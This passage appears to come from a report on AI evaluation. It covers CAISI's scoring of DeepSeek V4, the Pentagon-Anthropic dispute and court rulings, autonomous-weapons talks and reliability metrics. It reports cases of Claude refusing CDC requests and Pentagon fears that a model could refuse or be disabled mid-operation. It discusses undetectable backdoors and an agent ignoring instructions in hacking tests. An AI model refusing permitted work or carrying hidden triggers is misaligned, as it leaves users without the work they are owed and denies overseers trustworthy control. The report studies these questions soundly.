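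V4 is within five points of Opus 4.6 on the first six benchmarks and ahead on four of them. CAISI's results therefore give some support to DeepSeek's figures. On the last three, V4 is 14 to 17 points behind Opus 4.6 and at least 33 behind GPT-5.5. The hacking score is less certain than the others because CAISI ran only some of the 285 challenges on V4 and estimated the full result.

The agreement in mathematics is weak evidence that the models are equally able. OTIS-AIME has 30 problems, and strong models solve nearly all of them, so the test cannot show which model would do better on harder problems.

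### From solved tasks to an ability score

CAISI combined the results using an approach based on item response theory, which psychologists developed to compare students and exam questions. It treats each AI model as a student with an ability, θ, and each task as a question with a difficulty, δ. The chance that the model solves the task is

p = σ(θ − δ) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A model has a 50% chance of succeeding at a task whose difficulty equals the model's ability. CAISI estimated the abilities and difficulties that best fitted the successes and failures of 35 models on 16 benchmarks, including older ones.

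The odds of success, p/(1 − p), are e^(θ − δ). Dividing one model's odds by another's on the same task cancels the difficulty, δ, and leaves e^(θ₁ − θ₂). The method therefore assumes that the ratio of two models' odds is the same on every task.

CAISI reported the models' abilities in points, as in chess ratings. GPT-5.5 scored 1260, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and V4 scored 800. In the V4 evaluation, CAISI said that 200 points multiplied the odds by three, so the 460 points between V4 and GPT-5.5 multiply them by 3^(460/200), or about 12.5. In the GLM-5.2 report, CAISI said that 400 points multiplied the odds by ten, which gives 10^(460/400), or about 14. The scale is probably the same in both, because a factor of ten for 400 points means 3.16 for 200, which rounds to three.

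| V4's chance of solving a task | GPT-5.5's chance |
|---|---|
| 10% | About 60% |
| 50% | About 93% |
| 90% | About 99% |

A factor of 12 to 14 sounds larger than the differences in the benchmark scores. On PortBench, for example, the odds for scores of 44% and 78% differ by a factor of only 4.5. Much of this discrepancy arises because a benchmark mixes easy and hard tasks. Suppose a model's chances of solving three tasks are 98%, 50% and 2%, which average 50%. Multiplying its odds on each task by 12.5 raises these chances to 99.8%, 93% and 20%, but raises the average only to 71%.

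Each of the two scores has a 95% margin of error of 28 points. If the errors are independent, the gap is 460 points, plus or minus 40, which corresponds to a factor of roughly 10 to 18 in odds. This margin does not account for how the gap might change with different benchmarks.

A single ability score also fits V4 poorly. Opus 4.6 is 199 points ahead, so its odds of success should be triple V4's on every task, but V4 did slightly better on all three mathematics tests and on FrontierScience. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* describes an alternative that gives each model four ability scores. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, note that AI benchmark data often differ from the human test data for which statisticians developed the standard methods. CAISI had 35 models, far fewer than the thousands of students exam boards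 usually have.

CAISI converted the score into months by finding when the best American models had reached V4's level. It found that V4 performed about as well as GPT-5, which was released eight months earlier. The lag in months therefore also depends on how fast American models were improving.

### How the choice of tests moves the gap

CAISI gave equal weight to each of five subjects, and to each benchmark within a subject. Abstract reasoning had only one benchmark in the V4 results, ARC-AGI-2, so that test counted for as much as all three mathematics competitions together. Simple averages of the scores in the table, which are not CAISI's ability scores, show how much this matters:

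| Method | DeepSeek V4 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weight for each subject | 63% | 71% | 83% |
| Equal weight for each benchmark | 72% | 77% | 87% |
| PortBench, ARC-AGI-2 and CTF-Archive-Diamond left out | 88% | 87% | 92% |

GPT-5.5 stays ahead under all three methods, but how V4 compares with Opus 4.6 depends on whether the last three benchmarks are included. Leaving them out would be hard to justify, because strong models still differ most on them. A company that wants an AI agent to write software should probably give more weight to PortBench than to school mathematics, while a tutoring service might reasonably do the reverse.

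The gap also varied with the measure in SPAR's *Close, But How Close?* (2026), a research project covering 447 models, which put the American lead at between 1.4% and 6.8%. It found that developers' own scores were on average five percentage points higher than independent ones, with no significant difference between American and Chinese companies. DeepSeek's favourable choice of tests may therefore be normal in the industry.

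### Agent software and token budgets

A language model needs software that runs its commands and returns the results to carry out a long programming task. CAISI used the same simple agent software for every model in its agent tests. It also limited how much text a model could read and write, measured in tokens (words or pieces of words). The limit per task was one million "weighted" tokens on PortBench and CTF-Archive-Diamond, and half a million on SWE-Bench Verified.

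Under the weighting described in the GLM-5.2 report, tokens the model writes count in full, new text it reads counts at 23%, and all the text it reads, including repeats, counts at a further 2%. An agent that writes 300,000 tokens, reads a million new ones, and rereads its notes until its total reading reaches 20 million tokens uses 300,000 + 230,000 + 400,000, or 930,000 weighted tokens. A model that works in many small steps can therefore run out of budget on a task it could otherwise have finished.

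CAISI acknowledges that its scores on SWE-Bench Verified tend to be lower than those of other evaluators, probably because of its instructions, agent software and budgets. GLM-5.2's mathematics scores were 5–10% lower when CAISI left out a prompt that Z.ai had supplied, which is more than the gap between most of the models CAISI compared.

Equal budgets stop an evaluator from giving more time to the model it favours, but they don't account for price. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared V4 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 on hacking tasks that both always solved. V4 cost $0.28 per task and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50. A user could run V4 about 45 times for the price of one Opus 4.5 run, which would help if the user could recognise a correct solution.

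A larger budget does not necessarily help the weaker model catch up. When AISI raised its limit from 2.5 million tokens per attempt to 50 million per task, its conclusions about which models were comparable stayed the same. Z.ai also timed its later model, GLM-5.3, against Anthropic's Mythos 5 at developing attacks. Baptista and Chen reported that GLM-5.3 had finished 105 tasks after two hours and Mythos 5 had finished 181. After six hours the totals were 130 and 247, so GLM-5.3 had fallen from 58% of Mythos 5's total to 53%. Budgets change the scores, but neither result suggests that CAISI's limits caused V4's lag.

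### Tests that outsiders cannot see

PortBench and the version of ARC-AGI-2 that CAISI used are held-out benchmarks, meaning their owners keep the tasks private so developers cannot train models on them. If a model was trained on the questions, a high score may reflect memorization instead of ability. Outsiders cannot rule this out for public benchmarks by examining V4, because the downloadable model does not include a record of its training data.

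But DeepSeek cannot inspect PortBench either, so it cannot find out whether the instructions were ambiguous, whether the scoring rejected correct programs or whether the tasks suited the way American models usually work. Publishing the tasks would answer these questions, but it would also let every developer train on the tasks. When CAISI released the V4 results, it promised to publish an in-depth description of PortBench later. A description would help outsiders judge what the test is meant to measure, but they need to see the tasks and answers to find mistakes in the test.

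V4's software scores fit the suspicion that it does worse on unfamiliar tests, but the private benchmark, PortBench, may also be harder for weaker models of any nationality. V4 scored 74% on the public benchmark and 44% on PortBench, a drop of 30 points. GPT-5.5 dropped by only three points, but OpenAI's smaller GPT-5.4 mini dropped by 32, from 73% to 41%. V4 also did badly on the hacking benchmark, which CAISI describes as public, and this counts against secrecy as a simple explanation for its low scores.

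Some developers may also have more access to private test questions than others. CAISI ran DeepSeek's model on servers it controlled but sent questions to the American models through online services, so DeepSeek had less opportunity to collect the questions. The ARC Prize Foundation, which owns ARC-AGI-2, calls this set of puzzles "semi-private" because a limited number of outside parties may have seen them. There is no evidence that an American company trained on the questions.

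### CAISI's precautions and its place in government

CAISI took several precautions against an unfair result. It says it committed to its benchmarks before seeing the scores. It used the settings DeepSeek recommended, and it reproduced DeepSeek's own score on GPQA-Diamond to check that the model was running properly.

Reproducing a known result is a form of calibration, as when Weber's critics fed pulses of known energy into their detectors. Matching DeepSeek's score on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice test, shows that CAISI had set up the model correctly for answering questions, but not that CAISI's agent software let V4 perform at its best on long tasks, where the disputed gap is largest. Reproducing one of DeepSeek's agent results with DeepSeek's own software would have been a more useful check.

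Choosing the benchmarks in advance prevents one kind of bias, but an evaluator can still choose tests that favour one side. That concern is reasonable for CAISI, which NIST describes as a key part of efforts to "secure and advance American leadership in AI". When the 2025 report came out, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said it was clear that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted".

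CAISI's independence has since become more doubtful. In June 2026 the administration reportedly told it to stop publishing reports on the capabilities of leading models, according to Hsiao (2026), in *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*. In November, ABC News published an Associated Press report, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), that officials had asked CAISI's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that the White House might alter or mute findings to suit the technology industry. Others thought the move might bring the centre more money and influence. By then the government had renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

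The Associated Press also said that the centre had stopped publishing its research. But NIST lists assessments published after June of three models, all Chinese: GLM-5.2, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, which CAISI tested jointly with AISI. Even if every score is accurate, this selection gives the public much more detail about the weaknesses of Chinese models than about those of American ones.

Some of CAISI's findings run against its government's interest. In 2025 it found that an American model cost 35% less than DeepSeek's best for similar performance, but in 2026 it found DeepSeek's V4 cheaper than the comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks. It also reported that GLM-5.2 resisted hijacking well. American politicians do not all gain from making Chinese models look weak. In a joint report, the House Homeland Security Committee (November 2026) stressed Chinese models' "near-frontier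 performance" to argue that they were a growing risk. It added that their behaviour could differ in ways that ordinary evaluations might miss. That is possible, but it also means a good test result would not reassure the committee.

DeepSeek, Chinese officials and Chinese evaluators do not appear to have published a detailed reply to CAISI's 2025 report or its evaluation of V4. The closest source for DeepSeek's side is its technical paper, which came out before CAISI's results.

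### Changes in later evaluations

CAISI has kept revising its method. Its December 2025 evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking gave only the percentage of tasks solved on each benchmark, with no overall ability score. The GLM-5.2 report of July 2026 kept the scoring model it had used for V4 but changed much around it:

| | DeepSeek V4, May 2026 | GLM-5.2, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks behind the overall score | 16 | 15 |
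| ARC-AGI-2 | Included | Absent from the results |
| Hacking | Part of the overall score | Also has a separate score and a new test, ExploitBench |
| Developer's results reproduced | GPQA-Diamond | GPQA-Diamond and AIME 2026, a mathematics test |
| Uncertainty in the trend over time | No band reported | 95% confidence band |

The separate hacking score is an improvement because one number may not describe every skill. CAISI found GLM-5.2 about level with a six-month-old American model overall and with a four-month-old one in hacking. The second reproduced result is a smaller improvement because it comes from another set of short-answer questions. Changing the benchmarks also makes lags harder to compare. V4 had done badly on ARC-AGI-2, so leaving that test out could explain part of the apparent narrowing from eight months to six.

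CAISI published an assessment of GLM-5.3 on 17 September, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). The assessment covered hacking, so it did not update the overall comparison.

### Open weights as a form of access

DeepSeek publishes V4's weights, the numbers that determine how the model responds, so anyone with enough computing power can rerun the public benchmarks with a different budget or better agent software, without asking DeepSeek or CAISI. Outsiders could not check the Patriot records independently, because the Pentagon kept them classified. But V4 has 1.6 trillion weights, so running it requires a server full of expensive chips.

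AISI ran its own hacking tests on V4. On 70 short tasks, V4 performed about as well as Opus 4.5, which was released five months earlier. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, it did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was released seven months earlier and was not the best model even then. AISI considers the second comparison weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of that kind. The results make a lag of only two months in hacking unlikely, but they cannot confirm CAISI's overall figure of eight months because AISI tested only hacking. Barry, of the research group Epoch AI, estimated a similar lag for GLM-5.3 in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

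Open weights also allow outsiders to test whether a model behaves dependably. The security firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 repeatedly ignored instructions, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). In other tests, the model completed three of 13 complex attacks at least once. A single success shows that the model can complete an attack, but someone relying on it would also need to know how often it failed.

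Results from testing the published weights may not apply to every product built on them. A user can remove a model's refusals or add filters, and a hosting company may run a compressed version. CAISI therefore treats its refusal results only as evidence of how easily someone could misuse an unmodified model through prompts.

Outsiders still cannot repeat CAISI's whole comparison. For the capability tests in its GLM-5.2 report, CAISI used versions of GPT-5.5 and two Anthropic models with some safeguards switched off, so that refusals would not lower their scores. The public cannot use those versions. An outside researcher can download GLM-5.2 or V4 and check its scores on the public tests, but needs the American companies' cooperation to check their models' higher scores.

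## The Pentagon, Anthropic and the talks on autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a person approving each attack. In February 2026 Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude AI models, refused to let the US military use Claude in such weapons, saying that AI was not reliable enough. The Pentagon replied that Anthropic's restrictions were dangerous because Claude might stop working during an operation. Two courts have since reached opposite rulings on how the Pentagon treated the company. In November, governments meeting in Geneva agreed to spend two years drafting international rules for autonomous weapons.

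### The February ultimatum

US defence and intelligence agencies had been using Claude since 2024. The fullest account of what followed is Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, August 2026). The Pentagon had cleared Anthropic for top-secret work after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed an agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. That autumn it asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions on military use and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of the restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

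On 24 February, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, Hegseth would designate it a "supply chain risk", which would shut it out of military contracts. He also raised the possibility of using the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei pointed out that Hegseth was treating Claude as both essential and a security risk.

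*The Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO a 'liar' with a 'God complex'* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI and xAI had already agreed to let the Pentagon use their models for all lawful purposes. Amodei refused to do the same on 26 February. The next day President Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth told military contractors to stop doing any business with the company. On 3 March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws.

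### Anthropic's claim about autonomous weapons

In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) wrote that "frontier AI systems are simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". He said such weapons might prove critical to national defence, and did not reject them in principle.

The statement does not define a failure or give either a failure rate or an acceptable one. It mentions the danger to American troops and civilians, so attacking the wrong target would presumably count as a failure. In emails to the Pentagon, Amodei said Anthropic's position came from its training and testing of Claude and its knowledge of the model's "edge cases, and failure modes". That expertise is relevant, but an outsider could not check it without seeing the tests.

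An acceptable failure rate would also depend on how the military used the weapon. Suppose a drone examines 10,000 vehicles, ten of which are missile launchers. It recognises all ten but mistakes one in every 1,000 civilian vehicles for a launcher. The drone would classify about 99.9% of the vehicles correctly, but half of the 20 it attacked would be civilian.

By the rule of three, testers would need about 3,000 independent trials without a mistake to show that the drone misidentifies fewer than one civilian vehicle in 1,000. Even then, an enemy would look for disguises and decoys, and one that fooled a single drone might fool every drone running the same model.

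Neither side could easily have done these tests alone. Anthropic knew how it had trained Claude, but the Pentagon had the weapons, the test ranges and the experience of real operations. Amodei said Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on research to improve reliability, and that the Pentagon had not accepted.

The Pentagon does not seem to have argued that Claude was ready for use in autonomous weapons. Lin listed it as undisputed that models like Claude can make mistaken judgements and that the risk grows when they act with little or no human supervision. At the February meeting, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable". Nolan reported that the Pentagon said it did not intend to take humans out of targeting decisions, though the two sides may have meant different things by "autonomous".

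Anthropic also had a commercial reason to keep quiet about its product's limits, which makes the warning more credible, though it had a reputation for caution to protect. The claim is convincing if whoever wants to use the weapon has to prove that it is reliable, since nobody had published evidence that a model like Claude could do the job. The claim was about the models of February 2026, and Anthropic has released stronger ones since. Greater ability alone would not show that the newer models are reliable enough, because AI agents have tended to gain much more in accuracy than in reliability.

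### The Pentagon's claim about Claude

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, set out the department's case in a four-page memo on 2 March. He argued that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a war, that the model could "drift" as the company introduced new data, and that it might contain hidden biases or backdoors. He also wrote that Anthropic's contract terms gave the company an "operational veto".

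The two sides disagreed about whether some outcomes were failures. If an officer asked Claude to choose and attack a target without human approval and Claude declined, the Pentagon would count that as a failure, while Anthropic would think the model had avoided a dangerous mistake.

It is less clear whether Claude would have declined. Lin found that the restrictions on military use were purely contractual, and that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not see how the Pentagon used the model. But Anthropic also trains its models to follow certain principles, and this training can make them refuse requests. Claude might therefore have refused a military user without anyone at Anthropic intervening.

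The Pentagon offered three pieces of evidence that Anthropic's restrictions could disrupt its work:

- In 2025 Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency. The agency was using the ordinary commercial model, not the version Anthropic makes for national security work, and Anthropic helped to fix the problem.
- An Anthropic executive questioned the use of Claude in a military operation while talking to a software supplier. Michael did not identify any attempt to stop it, and Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection.
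- Michael said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon it would have to call the company in real time to request an exception to one of the bans.

The last of these is the most serious. If a missile is minutes away, a defence that depends on a phone call to a supplier is unreliable, however well the model works. The refusals at the CDC are weaker evidence, because they came from a different version of Claude and because nobody can calculate a failure rate without knowing how many requests were made.

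The Pentagon could have measured how often Claude refused. Before approving each new model, the Pentagon and its cloud providers test it on prompts that imitate real tasks, without Anthropic's supervision. If Claude answered 3,000 independent, representative prompts without a refusal, the Pentagon could estimate that the refusal rate was below one in 1,000. Running those prompts would be much easier than staging 3,000 attacks. But in the record it gave Lin, the Pentagon did not discuss its testing or explain why testing would be inadequate.

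Sabotage is harder to rule out, because a backdoor that responds only to a secret phrase could go undetected through millions of ordinary prompts. At a hearing in July, government lawyers argued that AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon cannot evaluate them as it would a piece of hardware, according to ABC News' *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026).

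That is a reasonable concern, but it applies to OpenAI's and xAI's models too. It also supports Amodei's warning about weapons, because if the Pentagon cannot test Claude well enough to know that it will keep working in an operation, the Pentagon also cannot know that Claude will choose the right targets.

The two reliability claims can both be true, since a model can be too error-prone to control a weapon and also too ready to refuse a lawful request. The dispute was mainly about whether the supplier or the military should decide which uses were too risky.

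### Judge Lin's ruling

On 27 August Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. By then the government had backed away from its argument that Anthropic could access Claude after delivery. It also conceded that Claude posed no more risk to national security than any other "black box" model.

Lin relied partly on a statement by Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector work. Ramasamy said that a deployed Claude model cannot change on its own, and that Anthropic cannot alter it or shut it down. To update Claude, the company has to train a new model, and the Pentagon decides whether to install it. Courts reviewing a government decision normally consider only the records behind it, but Lin accepted the statement as background because those records contained nothing about how the technology worked. The government did not rebut the statement, and used Ramasamy's description of the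 Pentagon's testing in its own argument.

This evidence came from an interested party, but it was specific, and the Pentagon was in a good position to contradict it. It makes remote interference with a deployed model very unlikely. It is less relevant to refusals, which could come from the model's original training.

The government argued that the court should defer to its expertise in predicting supply chain risks. Lin answered that the designation failed "even according maximum deference", because the government had given no articulable reason to suspect secret sabotage, and arguing openly over a contract was not sabotage.

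Lin also considered the government's conduct. Two days after writing the memo, and a day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei to say "we are very close here" on the contract. The government later discussed working with Anthropic on its new Mythos model. Lin concluded that the government did not really fear sabotage and had punished the company for criticising it, in violation of the First Amendment. The ruling covered the designation under one law, Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. It left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

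### The appeals ruling and the dissent

Anthropic had to challenge the other designation separately, in the federal appeals court in Washington, known as the D.C. Circuit. The two laws define a supply chain risk differently:

| | Law in Lin's case | Law in the D.C. Circuit's case |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function or otherwise "subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data or otherwise "manipulate" it |
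| Outcome | Lin struck down the designation | The appeals court upheld it, 2-1 |

The second definition is broader, so the two rulings are legally compatible, although the judges interpreted much of the same history very differently.

On 25 September 2026, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the D.C. Circuit majority in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* that the Pentagon had "ample support" for its conclusion. Katsas gave three reasons. Anthropic admitted that it builds restrictions into Claude, the restrictions had stopped Claude from performing government tasks "on more than one occasion", and a dispute over a military operation had left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would "perform as needed and intended".

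Lin had treated the CDC's problem as a fault that Anthropic fixed, and the question about the operation as a single remark that led to nothing. The majority considered such incidents enough to justify the Pentagon's doubts. Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" of overly constrained models shutting down and causing operations to fail (quoted in Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026).

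The majority did not have to decide how likely this was. It held that balancing the risks of a new technology was part of the secretary's job, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In April the same court had refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case, because it did not want to manage how the Pentagon obtained AI during a war. The ruling therefore shows that judges will accept the Pentagon's uncertainty as grounds for excluding a supplier, but it is not a finding that Claude is unreliable.

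At the hearing in May, Katsas worried that "the model is still unpredictable", and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. These concerns apply to AI models in general, but Anthropic stood apart because it refused to accept the contract term. The majority held that the Pentagon had acted because of that refusal, not because of the company's public views on AI.

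In dissent, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson concluded that the law did not authorise the Pentagon's action, so she did not rule on the free speech question, according to Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026). On this view, the Pentagon's technical doubts could not make the designation lawful.

The majority's approach makes sense for buying software, since a military should be able to stop using a product without proving that it will fail. It is harder to defend for a designation that keeps a company out of other firms' military contracts. Anthropic told the court that it risked losing hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars in contracts. For a penalty of that size, it seems reasonable to ask the Pentagon for at least its own test results.

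On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The company says in its petition that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even without evidence of hostility (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Frazier argues in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026) that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its reading, and that the debates in Congress point to a different kind of threat. The court had apparently not decided by 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that it would probably agree to a rehearing.

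### US rules for testing autonomous weapons

The Pentagon has its own policy on whether an autonomous weapon is ready for use, Directive 3000.09, which it revised in January 2023. The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve every attack.

The directive also requires tests to ensure that a weapon works as expected in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts and takes countermeasures. The weapon must keep to the area and time its operators intended. If it can't, it must break off the attack or get further instructions from them. Developers must make failures unlikely, limit their consequences, and retest the weapon after changes, including those that come from machine learning. Senior officials must approve most new autonomous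 weapons before development begins and again before the military uses them.

These rules guard against scripted trials like those of the early American missile defences, but the directive sets no maximum failure rate and no minimum number of trials. Officials decide in each case how much evidence is enough.

The Pentagon could argue that this policy made Anthropic's ban unnecessary, since the military would have to test any weapon that used Claude. Anthropic could reply that the Pentagon can rewrite its own directive, and that the deputy secretary can waive the senior review when the military need is urgent. A contract would have given the company a say in any change. Both arguments are sound, and choosing between them depends on how much one trusts the Pentagon to follow its rules under pressure.

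The directive is public, but the Pentagon does not routinely publish which weapons officials have reviewed under it, their test protocols or their failure rates. In May 2025 Hegseth cut about half the staff of the office that oversees operational testing.

### The strike on a school in Minab

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026, the day after Hegseth announced Anthropic's designation. American forces were finding and selecting targets with the help of Maven, an AI system from the software company Palantir. Maven reportedly ran Claude at the time. Maven helped the military strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, an average of one every 86 seconds, though many teams may have been working at once.

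One strike killed about 120 children at a school in the Iranian city of Minab. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) describes press reports that cite US officials and attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). Amodei said in June that a human makes the final decision, and he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike, The Next Web reported that month. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

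Palantir's statement and the press reports could both be true. If the military's records wrongly listed the school as a military site, the software might have displayed the record correctly and still helped send a missile there. A definition of failure that covered the data, the warnings and the people who approved the strike would describe the danger to the children better than one that counted only software faults.

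To work out what happened, investigators would need to know when someone last checked the information about the building, what Maven showed its users and how much time they had to review it. Only the government is likely to have all of this. Amodei's uncertainty fits Lin's finding that Anthropic cannot see what the Pentagon asks Claude to do.

The strike suggests that human approval may be a weak safeguard when people have to judge many targets quickly from the same faulty information. It is not direct evidence about fully autonomous weapons if, as Amodei says, a person made the decision. One strike is also not enough to calculate a failure rate, even for Maven. The Pentagon would have to say how many of the other targets were mistakes.

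### The talks in Geneva

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 members that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. Members decide by consensus, so a few countries can block an agreement that most others want.

The members' texts so far contain little about how to measure reliability. In 2019 they endorsed 11 guiding principles, one of which is that risk assessments should be part of designing, testing and deploying these weapons. In 2023 their expert group added that states should, when necessary, limit a weapon's types of target and the duration, area and scale of its operation. The group's later working draft called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control".

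Limits of this kind can make a weapon more predictable. Testers are more likely to cover the relevant conditions for a weapon that attacks only missiles over the sea for ten minutes than for one that searches a city for a week. But neither the principles nor the 2023 report sets a maximum failure rate or gives other countries a right to see test results. A numerical limit would raise the same testing problems as the one proposed for cluster munitions.

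The main positions at the conference that ended on 21 November are listed below. The source is the legal news service Jurist unless another is named.

| | Position |
|---|---|
| United States | Preferred voluntary norms to a binding treaty, and proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, according to The Science Diplomat (November 2026) |
| Russia | Said existing law already covers these weapons, raised procedural objections and wanted to balance humanitarian concerns with states' defence interests |
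| International Committee of the Red Cross | Wants binding rules that preserve "meaningful human control" over the use of force |
| Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups | Wants binding rules, including a ban on autonomous weapons that target people |

Since 2021 the Red Cross has called for a ban on autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. Under the laws of war, commanders must judge each attack, and they cannot tell from an average success rate whether a weapon will mistake the bus in front of it for a troop carrier. Commanders who know that it confuses the two can keep it away from bus routes, which they would not know to do if they knew only that it was right 99% of the time.

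The United States and Russia could correctly reply that existing law already forbids indiscriminate attacks, whatever the weapon. But that law leaves each government to decide in private whether its own weapon is predictable enough. A treaty could at least define what governments have to show, although it would not help much unless others could check the evidence.

The conference instructed the expert group to draft an international instrument in 2027 and 2028, but put off deciding whether it will be binding. Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one, and called the result a diluted mandate. The Red Cross also regretted the outcome. Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference, called it a "significant step forward" and said the consensus rule had made an immediate treaty mandate impossible.

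### Civilian harm and the moral objection

Some supporters of autonomous weapons argue that a ban could lead to more civilian deaths. Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist, argued in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010) that a robot does not have to protect itself, so it can hold its fire when a frightened soldier would shoot. It also feels no anger or desire for revenge. In a 2018 working paper for the Geneva talks, the United States said that automated targeting could make attacks more accurate, and gave self-destruct mechanisms as an example of autonomy that reduces the danger to civilians. However, the M85 bomblet's self-destruct mechanism worked much less well in Lebanon than its supporters had promised.

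This is a serious argument, because human soldiers also kill civilians by mistake. To test it, researchers would need to compare the weapons with soldiers doing the same job in similar conditions. Comparing driverless cars with human drivers is difficult even with police records and hundreds of millions of miles of driving. Armies publish far less about their mistakes, and many of those killed have nobody to report their deaths.

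A lower failure rate might also not reduce total harm. If autonomous weapons halved the number of civilians killed per attack, but armies attacked three times as often because attacks were cheaper and put fewer of their own soldiers at risk, civilian deaths would rise by half.

Other critics would object to the weapons even if tests showed that they never hit the wrong target. Christof Heyns, then the United Nations expert on unlawful killings, argued in a 2013 report that machines should not have the power of life and death over people. He reasoned that a machine does not understand what it means to kill someone and that nobody can hold it responsible.

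Defenders can answer that a person still decides to launch the weapon, and that an artillery crew shelling a distant position does not consider each victim either. They can also ask whether it is right to let more civilians die so that a human makes the decision. Critics can reply that the person launching an autonomous weapon may not know whom it will attack, and that the fact that militaries already kill at a distance does not justify extending the practice. The two sides disagree about values, and test results can inform that disagreement only by showing how many people would die under each choice.

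Anthropic objected to autonomous weapons because, Amodei said, the technology was not ready and lacked proper oversight. Better evidence and safeguards could in principle have removed the reason for that restriction. But the company's objection to mass surveillance rested mainly on democratic values, so a more reliable model would have done little to address it.

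## Shared tests and outside access for AI systems since 2025

Anthropic and the Pentagon argued about Claude's reliability without a shared definition of failure, a test they both accepted, or an outsider who had seen the evidence. Since 2025, researchers, governments and companies have tried to provide these for AI models in general. Most of their work concerns agents doing ordinary jobs such as customer service and programming, so little of it applies directly to weapons.

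### Princeton's reliability metrics

Most benchmarks report how many tasks an agent solved in a single run. Rabanser and colleagues, at Princeton University, wanted to know whether the agent would do the same on the next run. They looked at how engineers judge aircraft, nuclear reactors and cars, and divided reliability into four dimensions with twelve metrics:

| Dimension | Question | Metrics |
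|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Does the agent do the same thing when it repeats a task? | Outcome, types of action, order of actions, resources used |
| Robustness | Does it still work when conditions change? | Failing tools, changed data formats, reworded instructions |
| Predictability | Does its stated confidence show when it will fail? | Calibration, discrimination, Brier score |
| Safety | How often does it break rules, and how badly? | Compliance, severity of harm |

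To measure the consistency of outcomes, the researchers run each task several times and find the share of runs that succeed, p. The score for the task is

(2p − 1)²

An agent's score on each task is 1 if it always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. Its overall score is the average over all tasks.

Suppose two agents each attempt ten tasks five times. Agent A solves six tasks every time and never solves the other four. Agent B solves each task three times out of five. Both have an accuracy of 60%, but A's consistency is 1 and B's is (2 × 0.6 − 1)², or 0.04.

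A company could give A the six tasks that A can do and keep the other four for people. It could not safely leave B unsupervised on any task, because B has only about an 8% chance of getting the same task right five times in a row. But B may be more useful to someone who can recognise a correct answer, because it has a 99% chance of getting a task right at least once in five attempts.

The formula for rewording is simpler. It divides the agent's accuracy on reworded instructions by its accuracy on the originals, with a maximum of 1. An agent that falls from 80% to 60% scores 0.75. For the Brier score, the agent states its confidence, c, after each task, and y is 1 if it succeeded and 0 if it failed:

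1 − average of (c − y)²

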